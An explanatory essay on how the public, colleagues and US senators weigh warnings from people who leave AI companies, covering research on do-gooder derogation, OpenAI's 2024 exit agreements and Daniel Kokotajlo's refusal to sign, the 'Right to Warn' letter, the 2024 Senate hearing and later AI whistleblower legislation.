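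Colleagues who stay at an AI company could have resigned too, so they resemble the people who declined to sign. Most of the public never had that choice, so a resignation that irritates colleagues may impress everyone else. *Do-gooder derogation in children* supports the idea that people are irritated because they compare themselves with the person who made the sacrifice. Children preferred a generous character to an ungenerous one, but less strongly when another child had given more than they had. Their preference did not weaken when an adult had outdone them. A teacher who reads about an engineer forfeiting millions of dollars is similarly unlikely to take it as a comment on her own conduct.

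People who comply with an objectionable request do not always resent someone who refuses it. Dutch students who mostly supported gay rights, but had just written an essay against gay rights, still thought better of someone who refused to write such an essay than of someone who refused to write one in favour. But opposing gay rights is unpopular in the Netherlands, which made it easier for the students to prefer the person who refused to write against them.

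Rank may also matter. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) found that people who object to something at work on moral grounds seem less warm to others, but that this effect is smaller when the objector holds legitimate power. A junior researcher may therefore be received more coldly than a team leader who says the same thing.

Colleagues' resentment can also reach the public, because journalists and legislators ask these colleagues what the departed researcher was like. The colleagues know the person and the work, so their answers are useful. But they have a motive to find fault, and listeners should allow for that, as they should for the researcher's own motives.

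### Disliking the speaker and still changing one's mind

In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) asked 47 meat-eating students for three words that came to mind about vegetarians, a moral minority whose diet can feel like a criticism to people who eat meat. Nearly half gave at least one negative word, usually about character, such as "self-righteous". On a morality scale from −3 to +3, the students rated vegetarians only 0.32 points above meat-eaters, but they expected vegetarians to rate themselves 2.89 points above meat-eaters. The larger the gap a student expected, the more negative the words tended to be (r = −0.52).

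The study did not measure what vegetarians actually thought of meat-eaters. Colleagues may likewise resent a departing researcher for a judgement she has never made. She could try to prevent this by saying that reasonable people might stay. Bolderdijk and colleagues suggested that a similar disclaimer would make moral choices less threatening, but did not test it. If she believes the work could kill everyone, though, she may not be able to offer that disclaimer honestly.

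In a second experiment, 255 students rated vegetarians either before or after considering how vegetarians would judge them. Those who considered vegetarians' judgment first rated vegetarians 0.17 points less favourably on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. But they were also slightly less favourable to eating meat (4.92 compared with 5.15). A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, although it became clearer when Minson and Monin adjusted for how harshly each student had rated vegetarians.

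This hints that people can disparage a critic and still move towards the critic's view, but the result may instead be due to timing. Students in the other group answered the questions about meat immediately after thinking about vegetarians' disapproval, so they may have defended meat more strongly than usual. Also, within each group, students who were harsher about vegetarians tended to be keener on meat. A company that surveyed its staff after a resignation would need to ask separately whether they respected the person who left and whether they had become more worried about AI.

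### When the speaker also gains

Some departing researchers benefit from leaving by moving to a rival, raising money or becoming well known. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) found that people can judge a good deed with a private benefit more harshly than selfish behaviour that does no good. In the first experiment, 162 adults read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Those who read only one version rated his morality at 4.75 out of 9 if she worked at a homeless shelter and 5.62 if she worked at a coffee shop. Those who read both versions rated him about equally moral in each, and recognised that helping at the shelter did more good.

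Newman and Cain argue that a charitable act makes people imagine someone doing the same thing for unselfish reasons. On their account, the volunteer at the shelter falls short of that standard, but people don't think to apply it to the one at the coffee shop. To test this, they described a business owner who wanted to promote his shops. He scored 5.70 if he gave millions to charity and 6.34 if he spent the money on advertising. When they reminded readers that he could have done the other thing, the order reversed, to 6.53 for charity and 5.49 for advertising.

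A researcher who resigns over safety and then founds a company may suffer from the same comparison, because people can easily imagine her resigning and gaining nothing. They are less likely to ask whether a colleague who stayed and kept quiet could have behaved better. If Newman and Cain are right, reminding people that she could also have stayed and kept quiet would restore some of her credit.

Disapproval of private gain can also hurt the cause. Participants who imagined running a charity gave up an average of $173,000 in donations to avoid hiring a fundraiser who took a share of the proceeds, compared with $59,000 for those who imagined raising money for a corporation.

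In *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, Hafenbrädl (2026) attributes these reactions to a suspicion of cheating. He argues that people reserve praise and trust for those who have made a sacrifice to do good, and punish anyone who seems to claim more credit than they have earned. When he repeated the volunteering experiment with 798 people, the man at the shelter again scored lower, at 4.63 compared with 5.33. But when the man told the woman at the start that he was there only because he wanted to date her, the scores were almost identical, at 5.07 and 5.09.

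In another of Hafenbrädl's experiments, a resort owner cleaned up a beach to attract tourists. The 601 participants rated his morality at 6.53 if he advertised the clean-up and 6.98 if he kept quiet about it, although he made the same amount of money either way. On this theory, a larger sacrifice protects a departing researcher because she deserves more credit for it, but publicity makes her seem to claim more credit too. She would do well to disclose a new job or shares in a rival when she gives the warning, before someone else reveals them.

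However, these ratings are about character. The volunteer and the resort owner made no factual claims for readers to judge, and a researcher who looks calculating may still be right about what she saw.

### Seeming unlike the audience

People may also ignore activists because they do not want to be like them. *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues, 2013) found in five studies that negative stereotypes of environmentalists and feminists made people less willing to associate with them or do what they recommended. *Ironic impact of activists* (Curry, 2013) quotes a magazine's account of one of these studies, in which 140 Americans read an article in favour of sustainable living. Its writer was a stereotypical environmentalist, a less abrasive one, or someone whose profile did not mention activism. Readers felt less motivated to act when the writer was the stereotypical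 environmentalist than in either of the other cases.

That experiment varied the writer's image but not what the writer had given up. A researcher who leaves a highly paid job in San Francisco doesn't fit the stereotype of an activist very well, which may help her at first, but the advantage could shrink if she joins a campaign. Still, activists' image doesn't always hurt them, as SPSP, an association of social psychologists, noted in a summary of later work by Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel (2023). Stereotypes of activists vary, and some are positive.

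Protest tactics can also alienate people. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on what they called extreme protest, meaning actions that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. The movements included campaigns for animal rights, against Donald Trump and against abortion, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. Participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. They thought the tactics were immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters and so identified less with the movement.

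In five of the six experiments, participants also became less supportive of the cause itself, largely regardless of their earlier views. This is the best evidence in this literature that disapproval of a messenger can spread to the message. But supporting a cause is different from believing a factual claim. Someone might think AI could cause extinction and still refuse to back a movement that blocks roads.

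Feinberg and colleagues noted that disruptive protest can still attract attention and pressure institutions, which is why Stanford Graduate School of Business described the choice as a dilemma. Martijn van Zomeren, a psychologist commenting for Stanford Social Innovation Review, said the research needed testing in other cultures and political settings. The research also applies poorly to resignations, which disrupt nobody outside the company and mainly hurt the person who resigns.

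### When a sacrifice suggests a closed mind

A very large sacrifice can be strong evidence that a speaker is sincere and still make an observer wonder whether the speaker would have been alarmed no matter what the evidence showed. An example with invented numbers shows that this suspicion can be reasonable.

Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 researchers are zealots, who would be alarmed about AI in any circumstances and would make any sacrifice to warn people. Of the other 990, 30 per cent become alarmed if the danger is real and 10 per cent if it is not. An observer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and follows one researcher chosen in advance.

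| Share of alarmed non-zealots willing to make the sacrifice | Number who make it if the danger is real | Number who make it if it is not | Observer's belief after the chosen researcher makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40 | 20 | 18 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 13 | 11 | 12 per cent |

A more extreme sacrifice provides less evidence about AI because zealots make up most of the people willing to make it. This assumes that larger sacrifices deter open-minded people more than zealots. A speaker can weaken the suspicion that he is a zealot by pointing to times he changed his mind, or by saying what evidence would change it now.

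There is little experimental evidence that ordinary audiences see a sacrifice as a sign of zealotry. Bashir and colleagues warned that "seemingly zealous dedication to a social cause may backfire", according to the British Psychological Society. But in their study of 140 Americans, readers were told the writer was a typical activist, so they did not have to infer zealotry from a sacrifice. Sparkman and Attari did vary how much an advocate gave up, and found that extra sacrifices made little difference to her credibility.

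### The hunger strikes of September 2025

In early September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike and daily protest outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, because he wanted the company to stop trying to build ever more powerful AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker who had previously worked on AI safety, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi made a narrower demand, that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that the company would stop releasing its most advanced models if the other leading companies did the same.

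The technology site The Verge covered both protests in mid-September, describing the strikers' health as well as their demands. By then Trazzi had stopped after seven days, having nearly fainted twice. Sheremet continued longer, and Reichstadter went without food for about a month. Neither company agreed to their demands.

The hunger strikers did not work for the companies they were protesting against. Their fasts could show how strongly they believed the warning, but not that they had seen anything hidden from the public. They most directly reproached the staff who walked past them on the way to work. Other people might object less to a hunger strike than to a blocked highway, since the harm falls on the striker.

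Fasting alone does not show that all three men were zealots. Trazzi asked for a conditional promise and stopped fasting when his health suffered, which suggests that he was still weighing the downsides. Reichstadter had a longer history of dramatic protest, including climbing a bridge in Washington in 2022 over the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. An observer could reasonably conclude that he was unusually willing to take such risks for causes he believed in, and therefore treat his fast as weaker evidence about AI in particular.

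Hunger strikes can attract sympathy, especially from people who already identify with the striker. In April 1981 voters in Northern Ireland elected Bobby Sands to the British Parliament while he was on hunger strike in prison, demanding treatment as a political prisoner. Sands belonged to the Irish Republican Army, which was fighting to end British rule. He won by fewer than 1,500 votes in a constituency with a nationalist majority, and died the following month. His election shows that a hunger striker can win mass support, but not that his fast changed opponents' minds. The AI strikers had a much smaller community behind them.

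Critics were calling AI safety advocates fanatics well before most readers had heard of any particular sacrifice. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes political groups, backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump-allied technology figures, that label the whole community "doomers" and accuse it of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI.

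The label "fanatic" covers people who have given up nothing as well as people who have given up millions, so it cannot be based on anyone's sacrifice. It is also hard to reconcile with the charge of favouring Anthropic, because a fanatic is supposed to disregard self-interest and a lobbyist to serve it. In Eagly's terms, fanaticism is a knowledge bias and lobbying is a reporting bias, so forfeiting Anthropic shares helps a researcher rebut only the charge of lobbying.

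## The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024 and the researchers who refused to sign

Outsiders can rarely check what a departing researcher gave up, because companies keep contracts and shareholdings private. Daniel Kokotajlo's case is an exception because the standard exit contract he refused in April 2024 later leaked, along with emails in which OpenAI pressed other people to sign it.

### What the contract said

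The exit papers from OpenAI (2024) consisted of a letter and a General Release. The letter confirmed the employee's resignation and set a 60-day deadline to sign a "release of claims agreement" in order to keep their vested equity. Such an agreement is usually just a promise not to sue, but the General Release contained that promise and much more.

| Paragraph | What it provided |
|---|---|
| 1 | In return for signing, the employee keeps equity that has already vested |
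| 6 | The employee gives up all legal claims against OpenAI that the law allows people to give up |
| 10 | The employee keeps the terms secret forever, except from a lawyer, a tax adviser and immediate family |
| 11 | If the employee breaks the agreement, OpenAI can take back the equity and recover its legal costs |
| 12 | The employee keeps OpenAI's confidential information secret, including its forecasts, staffing and practices |
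| 14 | The employee makes no disparaging statements meant to harm OpenAI's reputation |
| 24 | The agreement is void if the employee does not sign within seven days |

In the agreement's first paragraph, OpenAI offered employees shares they already owned in return for their silence. Some lawyers argued online that this might make the contract unenforceable, since each side normally has to give something new. But an employee who signed could have tested that argument only in private arbitration, where the loser would usually pay the winner's legal fees.

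Former employees who signed could still lose their equity, because paragraph 11 let OpenAI recover it after any later breach. They therefore had a reason to stay quiet for as long as they held shares. Paragraph 10 kept the terms secret, so the public could not know that a former employee's silence might be required by a contract.

The agreement made exceptions for giving information to government agencies and exercising rights under labour law, but not for criticising the company to journalists or the public.

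### Seven days to decide

The 60 days in the letter were of limited use because the release itself lapsed after seven. Kelsey Piper quoted emails from that spring in her second Vox article on the subject, published on 22 May 2024. One departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, and OpenAI replied that it required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said it was just following the rules. A California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

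Most people signed. One former employee, whom Vox did not name, declined and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped the threat to cancel his equity but told him he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company's staff can sell their shares. That would have left him with no way to turn his equity into money. The founding documents of the company that held staff equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part in these sales and let it reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed.

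Kokotajlo is the only person Vox named as having refused to sign. Around the same time, Cullen O'Keefe, who left OpenAI to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI, said he was under no non-disparagement obligation. He may have refused to sign, but he might also have negotiated different terms or never received the contract.

Refusals were probably rare. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. Anyone who had refused to sign the release since then would have been free to reveal its terms, but nobody seems to have done so before 2024. However, anyone who refused and still hoped to sell shares would have had a reason to keep quiet.

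### What Kokotajlo turned down

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 from an AI safety organisation. In a June 2024 New York Times story, he said he had urged Sam Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety". He said Altman had claimed to agree, but little changed. In April 2024 he told his team he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence, and he left without signing the release.

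Daniel Kokotajlo put his vested equity at about $1.7 million. He had earlier estimated on an online forum that it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and he confirmed to a reader that this meant his family had about $15 left for every $85 he gave up. The two estimates are consistent if the family had about $2 million including the equity and $300,000 without it. Wikipedia's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* puts the equity alone at about $2 million. OpenAI's shares had no public market price, so all these figures are rough.

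Kokotajlo gave the 85 per cent figure when another forum user, who was thinking of raising money to repay part of his loss, asked how large it was. That gave Kokotajlo a reason to exaggerate, or at least to sound needy, but he said his family was fine and people should not worry about them. He explained that he had wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI. He was not yet sure what he would say, and the prospect of media attention scared him a little.

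Although he refused to sign the release, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. He could say that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, but he could not publish internal documents to show why.

### How OpenAI backed down

Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned on 14 May 2024. They had jointly led the team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike's first public explanation was only "I resigned." He said more on the morning of 17 May, and later that day Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed the contract that was keeping former staff quiet. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if they refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was,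 a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman posted his own response the next day. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He apologised for the provision about cancelling equity and said he had not known about it.

No report has contradicted the claim that OpenAI never took back vested equity. But that is weak evidence about how well the threat worked, because a company does not have to carry out a threat when nearly everyone gives in.

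Altman's claim of ignorance is harder to accept. Piper's second article reported that Kwon had signed the letter demanding a release, and that the equity company's founding documents, dated April 2023, carried three signatures, all Altman's. Executives sometimes sign documents without reading them closely, and his signature does not show that he knew about the emails to departing staff. Still, OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, so OpenAI had known about it for several weeks before Piper's first article.

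On 22 May OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from those they had signed, unless the clause was mutual. In a memo to former staff, it added that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the papers.

None of this settled which former employees could sell their equity. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Piper wanted a firm promise not to exclude critics from tender offers. When US senators later asked for a similar commitment, OpenAI responded instead by repeating that it would not cancel equity.

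### Whether he kept the equity

Kokotajlo almost certainly kept his vested equity. OpenAI had promised this in its memo to former staff, and according to Wikipedia, he confirmed it in May 2024. It is less clear whether he has since been able to sell any of it.

People who introduce Daniel Kokotajlo do not always mention that he kept his equity. In a 2025 podcast, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, said that refusing to sign had meant "giving up millions of dollars in equity". Listeners who hear only that version credit him with a loss he did not suffer. Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* describes him as "risking millions in equity", which is more accurate, although his own estimate was below $2 million.

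The equity Kokotajlo kept also affects how people should judge his later warnings. By the reasoning in Calvert's model, a researcher who has forfeited every share no longer speaks against a financial interest. If Kokotajlo still holds OpenAI equity, his warnings do go against his financial interest, because people who believe them might support rules that would reduce the equity's value.

### What the refusal is evidence of

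Kokotajlo would have lost his unvested equity by resigning even if he had signed. All that refusing gained him was freedom from the contract.

The cost of that freedom depends on how likely he thought OpenAI was to carry out its threat. If he put the chance at 10 per cent, his expected loss on $1.7 million was $170,000. On the forum he wrote as if he had already given up the equity, which suggests he thought the chance was much higher.

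The equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign was probably worth close to its full $1.7 million to him, despite his pessimism about AI. He told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 per cent. That would cut the equity's value to him to about $510,000 if he could not sell before a catastrophe, but OpenAI's tender offers might have let him sell earlier.

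The share of his wealth at stake is better evidence of his conviction than the dollar amount. Economists often assume that losing a given share of wealth hurts rich and poor people equally. On that assumption, falling from $2 million to $300,000 hurts about 20 times as much as losing $1.7 million out of $20 million. That comparison overstates the hardship for a 31-year-old with good job prospects, who could expect to earn much of the money again, but it suggests that a richer colleague would have to risk far more than $1.7 million to show the same conviction.

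It seems unlikely that he refused in order to impress people, because the contract was still secret in April 2024 and few people would have known there was anything to refuse. Someone who wanted applause would probably have chosen a more visible gesture and had a message ready.

But he did have something to gain among people who work on AI safety by refusing to sign. One forum user argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should be ruled out of leadership positions in the field. If future employers agreed, signing could have damaged his career. Still, avoiding that damage seems unlikely to have outweighed the probable loss of most of his family's savings.

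The refusal is therefore strong evidence that he sincerely distrusted OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, since he had worked on AI safety before he joined. In his favour, he had revised his forecasts as AI improved. In his previous job he had predicted that AI able to do anything a human can might arrive in 2050, but by June 2024 he thought there was a 50 per cent chance it would arrive by 2027. Someone whose alarm never depended on evidence would have had less reason to revise the date, though he might have revised it in the same direction anyway. He may also have made some or all of the change before he joined OpenAI, so it is not evidence of anything he saw there.

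### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. In it, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI companies hold important information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, they wrote, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

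1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Staff would have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Staff could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

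The first principle describes terms that OpenAI had put in its exit papers. The fourth is the most contentious, because it would let employees decide for themselves when the internal process has failed. Under the letter, staff should still use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists.

Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI, and four of those were still there. All four signed anonymously, as did two former employees. Kokotajlo said the current staff feared retaliation. Their caution is understandable, but readers could not tell what they had been in a position to see. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name, but press coverage focused on OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known academics in AI, endorsed the letter.

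"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" mentions human extinction once, at the end of a list of risks that starts with inequality. VentureBeat quoted that sentence alongside the demand for whistleblower protection. A reader could support the letter's four principles without thinking extinction likely, because the principles are about who may speak.

The signatories made few claims that the public could check. In the New York Times story, Kokotajlo alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Some OpenAI staff believed the version contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Microsoft denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Kokotajlo said other people had told him about the missing approval. His willingness to lose $1.7 million is a reason to think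 he believed them, but it doesn't show that they were right.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) predicted that the letter would be a "Rorschach test" in which readers saw what they already believed. Those who feared AI would take it as evidence that some insiders shared their fear, while doubters would see the same people predicting disaster again without compelling evidence. This was a guess by a journalist who sympathized with the signatories and did not measure anyone's reaction.

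Both readings can be reasonable, depending on how far one thinks contracts had silenced the signatories. If they could not reveal what they knew, one would expect a vague letter whether or not they had seen something alarming. The vagueness counts against them only if they could speak freely. By June 2024 OpenAI had lifted the non-disparagement terms but not the confidentiality agreements, so the signatories could criticize the company freely but could not publish its secrets.

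The New York Times reported the equity Kokotajlo had been ready to lose, but also noted that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that critics accuse of promoting doomsday scenarios about AI. In Eagly's terms, the lost equity gave readers less reason to suspect reporting bias, while those ties gave them more reason to suspect knowledge bias.

### The sacrifice or the contract?

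Most of the coverage in May 2024 was about the contract. Piper's first article gave Kokotajlo's refusal a single sentence, as an example of what the terms could cost. Her second, which set out the documents, did not mention him. Gizmodo followed it with a report on whether Altman had known about the threats to equity. Goldman (2024), writing in Fortune the day after the documents appeared, treated the affair as part of a series of scandals and resignations that had damaged OpenAI's image.

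OpenAI apologised for the clause and withdrew it within a week, but it conceded nothing about the dangers of AI. People didn't have to trust Kokotajlo or have an opinion about extinction to object to a company making departing staff sign an agreement to keep their pay.

His refusal still helped make the contract public. People who had signed could not safely admit that it existed, but Kokotajlo could confirm under his own name what he had risked by refusing. The sacrifice probably mattered more because it left him free to talk than because it impressed people who heard about it.

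No poll measured whether his sacrifice made the public more worried about AI. The clearest reactions come from online forums whose users already followed the subject closely, so those reactions are a poor guide to what other people thought. One commenter called his behaviour "genuinely heroic" but remained sceptical that an AI takeover was a significant risk.

A critic of the 2025 forecast that Kokotajlo helped publish made a similar distinction. He wrote that the refusal gave Kokotajlo a lot of credibility and that it would take a great deal to convince him that Kokotajlo was insincere. But he thought that years inside OpenAI had taught Kokotajlo to see AI much as the company's investors did, and that the forecast unintentionally repeated OpenAI's sales pitch. One of Kokotajlo's defenders replied that Kokotajlo had held broadly similar views for years before he joined. That answers the charge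 that OpenAI had shaped his opinions, but it also makes his alarm more predictable.

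## Former employees before the US Senate in September 2024

Four months after OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, a US Senate subcommittee questioned four people who had worked at AI companies or helped govern one. Senators praised their courage and asked what they had seen, but never mentioned any money or shares a witness had given up.

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing on 17 September 2024, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. According to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Blumenthal's office, it was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress.

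### The witnesses and their claims

| Witness | Former role | How it ended | Main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | OpenAI board member, 2021–2023 | Left in the deal that restored Sam Altman as chief executive | Companies seriously intend to build human-level AI; their internal safety rules are fragile when money is at stake |
| William Saunders | OpenAI researcher for three years | Resigned in February 2024 | OpenAI neglected security and put speed ahead of rigorous testing |
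| Margaret Mitchell | Google researcher from 2016 | Google dismissed her in 2021 | Companies don't understand their training data and leave ethics staff out of key decisions |
| David Evan Harris | Worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta, 2018–2023 | Left in 2023 | Voluntary self-regulation doesn't work |

Only Saunders was clearly a researcher who resigned in protest with equity at stake. Toner lost a board seat, but OpenAI's independent directors held no shares and she kept her job at Georgetown University. Mitchell did not choose her loss, because Google fired her. Harris did not say what he gave up by leaving Meta, and by 2024 he was advising a group that helped to draft AI bills in California.

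Saunders told the senators that OpenAI had threatened to take all the equity of departing employees who refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He did not say whether he had signed. OpenAI had since withdrawn the threat, so testifying probably put less of his money at risk than speaking out in February would have. His call for regulation went against his financial interest if he still held shares, but nobody asked any of the witnesses what they owned.

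Blumenthal put all four witnesses under oath. An oath works rather like the signals in Spence's model because it puts almost no burden on an honest witness but exposes a liar to prosecution. It gives some support to the most checkable claim in Saunders (2024), *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, that for long periods weak security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. No senator asked him for dates or documents.

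An oath does much less to make forecasts credible, because an honest mistake is not perjury. Saunders said he had thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years. Three years without such an event would hardly refute him, since a forecast of exactly 10 per cent implies a 90 per cent chance that it won't happen.

Toner supported Daniel Kokotajlo's allegation about Microsoft's unapproved release in India, which she described as a breach and said had made GPT-4 available to tens of thousands of users. She cited public reporting, but she had been on OpenAI's board at the time. Her support is useful because of that position, regardless of what she lost by leaving it.

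### How senators described the witnesses

Seven senators spoke. In the lightly edited *Transcript* by Hendrix (2024), nine of their speaking turns, six by Blumenthal and three by Hawley, refer to the witnesses' courage, independence, departure or inside knowledge. Some turns count in more than one row of this table.

| What the senator mentioned | Turns | What the reference was for |
|---|---|---|
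| Inside knowledge | 9 | Establishing trust, checking executives' claims and arguing for rules |
| A witness's departure | 4 | Criticising the companies and introducing whistleblower protection |
| Courage or conscience | 3 | Establishing trust |
| Having less financial interest than executives | 1 | Attacking executives' credibility |
| Lost pay or shares | 0 | |

Someone else might classify the remarks differently, but the count of zero would not change. For example, they might count Blumenthal's closing thanks to the witnesses for choosing to share their views as praise for courage.

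Only Hawley remarked on the witnesses' independence. He said that the executives who had testified earlier "always seem to have a very significant financial interest" in what they said, and that these witnesses had less reason to give an overly optimistic account. This is an example of Kelley's discounting principle, because an executive's shares could explain his optimism. But Hawley was only removing a reason to doubt the witnesses, and the same reasoning would apply to an academic who had never owned shares in an AI company.

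Blumenthal called the witnesses "insiders who have the courage to come forward". He later said that all of them had left AI companies over safety concerns, which was not true of Mitchell, whom Google had fired. Soon afterwards he said more loosely that they had left companies or dissociated themselves from them "in one way or another".

Blumenthal also relied on a statement against interest by someone who had given up nothing. In his opening remarks, he twice cited Altman's statement to senators that AI could do significant harm to the world, the second time as harm that "even" Altman thought possible.

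Saunders's account of the equity threat was the closest the hearing came to describing a financial sacrifice. Blumenthal responded by asking Mitchell for her thoughts and did not take up the account himself. A few minutes later, he did take up Toner's point, also made in the "Right to Warn" letter, that whistleblower laws may not cover practices that are worrying but legal. He called it "very important" and restated it.

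To test OpenAI's claims against Toner's inside knowledge, Hawley read out Altman's earlier testimony that the company tested its systems extensively before release, and asked her whether it was accurate. Toner said one could accurately describe the company's work that way, but that the question was how much testing was enough. Her answer was less damaging to Altman than Hawley may have hoped. By the reasoning in Eagly's model, a critic who passes up an easy chance to attack should seem less biased.

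The other five senators relied only on the content of the testimony. John Kennedy pressed Harris on how a licence for AI companies would help. Alex Padilla asked how to judge a new agreement that let government researchers test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Dick Durbin asked whether the government had the expertise to regulate AI at all. Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn spent much of their time on bills they already supported.

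Only Blumenthal addressed a question to Saunders by name, although Saunders had made the clearest sacrifice of any witness. Toner was probably more useful to senators who wanted to know how OpenAI made decisions, because she had sat on its board.

Senators hardly asked about extinction, and none asked Toner about it after she raised it in her opening statement. When Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would match human intelligence, Mitchell replied that she did not know what that would mean. Harris said the date might not matter much, because people worried about extinction and people worried about faked election videos wanted largely the same laws. Blumenthal agreed, since AI was already causing harm. Senators could therefore use the testimony to argue for regulation without deciding whether the most alarming forecasts were right.

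### Had the senators already made up their minds?

Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework for AI legislation in September 2023. It called for licensing, an independent oversight body and legal liability for AI companies. Saunders endorsed parts of it in his prepared statement. When Durbin asked whether the government could regulate AI, Harris referred him to "the excellent Blumenthal-Hawley framework", and Durbin replied that he had been hoping for that answer.

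Research on legislatures gives reason to expect this kind of selection. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) compiled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018, and found that partisan considerations affect how much committees seek information from outsiders and which outsiders they choose. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard and colleagues, 2019) used survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians, and found that their existing attitudes biased how they read evidence and that giving them more evidence increased the bias.

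If a chairman invites witnesses who he knows support his bill, his colleagues learn little from their support about whether the bill is good, because it was predictable. The witnesses may still have influenced the details. Blumenthal did not mention whistleblower protection when he listed the framework's principles at the start, but Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all asked for it, so whistleblower protection is the best place to look for an effect of their testimony.

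### Whistleblower bills after the hearing

On 15 May 2025 Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Its five other original sponsors included Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, who had all questioned the witnesses. The bill would bar companies from retaliating against staff who report serious dangers from AI, even where no law has been broken. Saunders and Toner had asked for protection that covered such cases.

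This overlap is suggestive, but Grassley had championed whistleblower laws since the 1980s. He had also written to OpenAI about its employee agreements in August 2024, before the hearing, after whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those agreements probably did more to prompt the bill than the four witnesses' testimony. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), more than 20 public interest groups cited retaliation and non-disclosure agreements when they urged Congress to pass the bill in June 2025.

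The bill had not left committee by July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judged the bill strong overall but warned that it could leave out contractors who test models and employees who report breaches of state AI law.

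In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House version, included similar protection in a much larger draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which his office published. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. A legislator who wants to protect whistleblowers might therefore still oppose it.

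California acted sooner, but only on its second attempt. Saunders and Kokotajlo had publicly supported SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that included whistleblower protection. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it twelve days after the Senate hearing. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which drew on a report by experts he had appointed. The report's influence on the law is better documented than the hearing's.

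SB 53 protects fewer people than its supporters wanted. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law's main protections apply to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher like Saunders would probably qualify, while someone like Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models, might not. Harris had told the senators that industry lobbyists often weakened the wording of California bills at the last minute.

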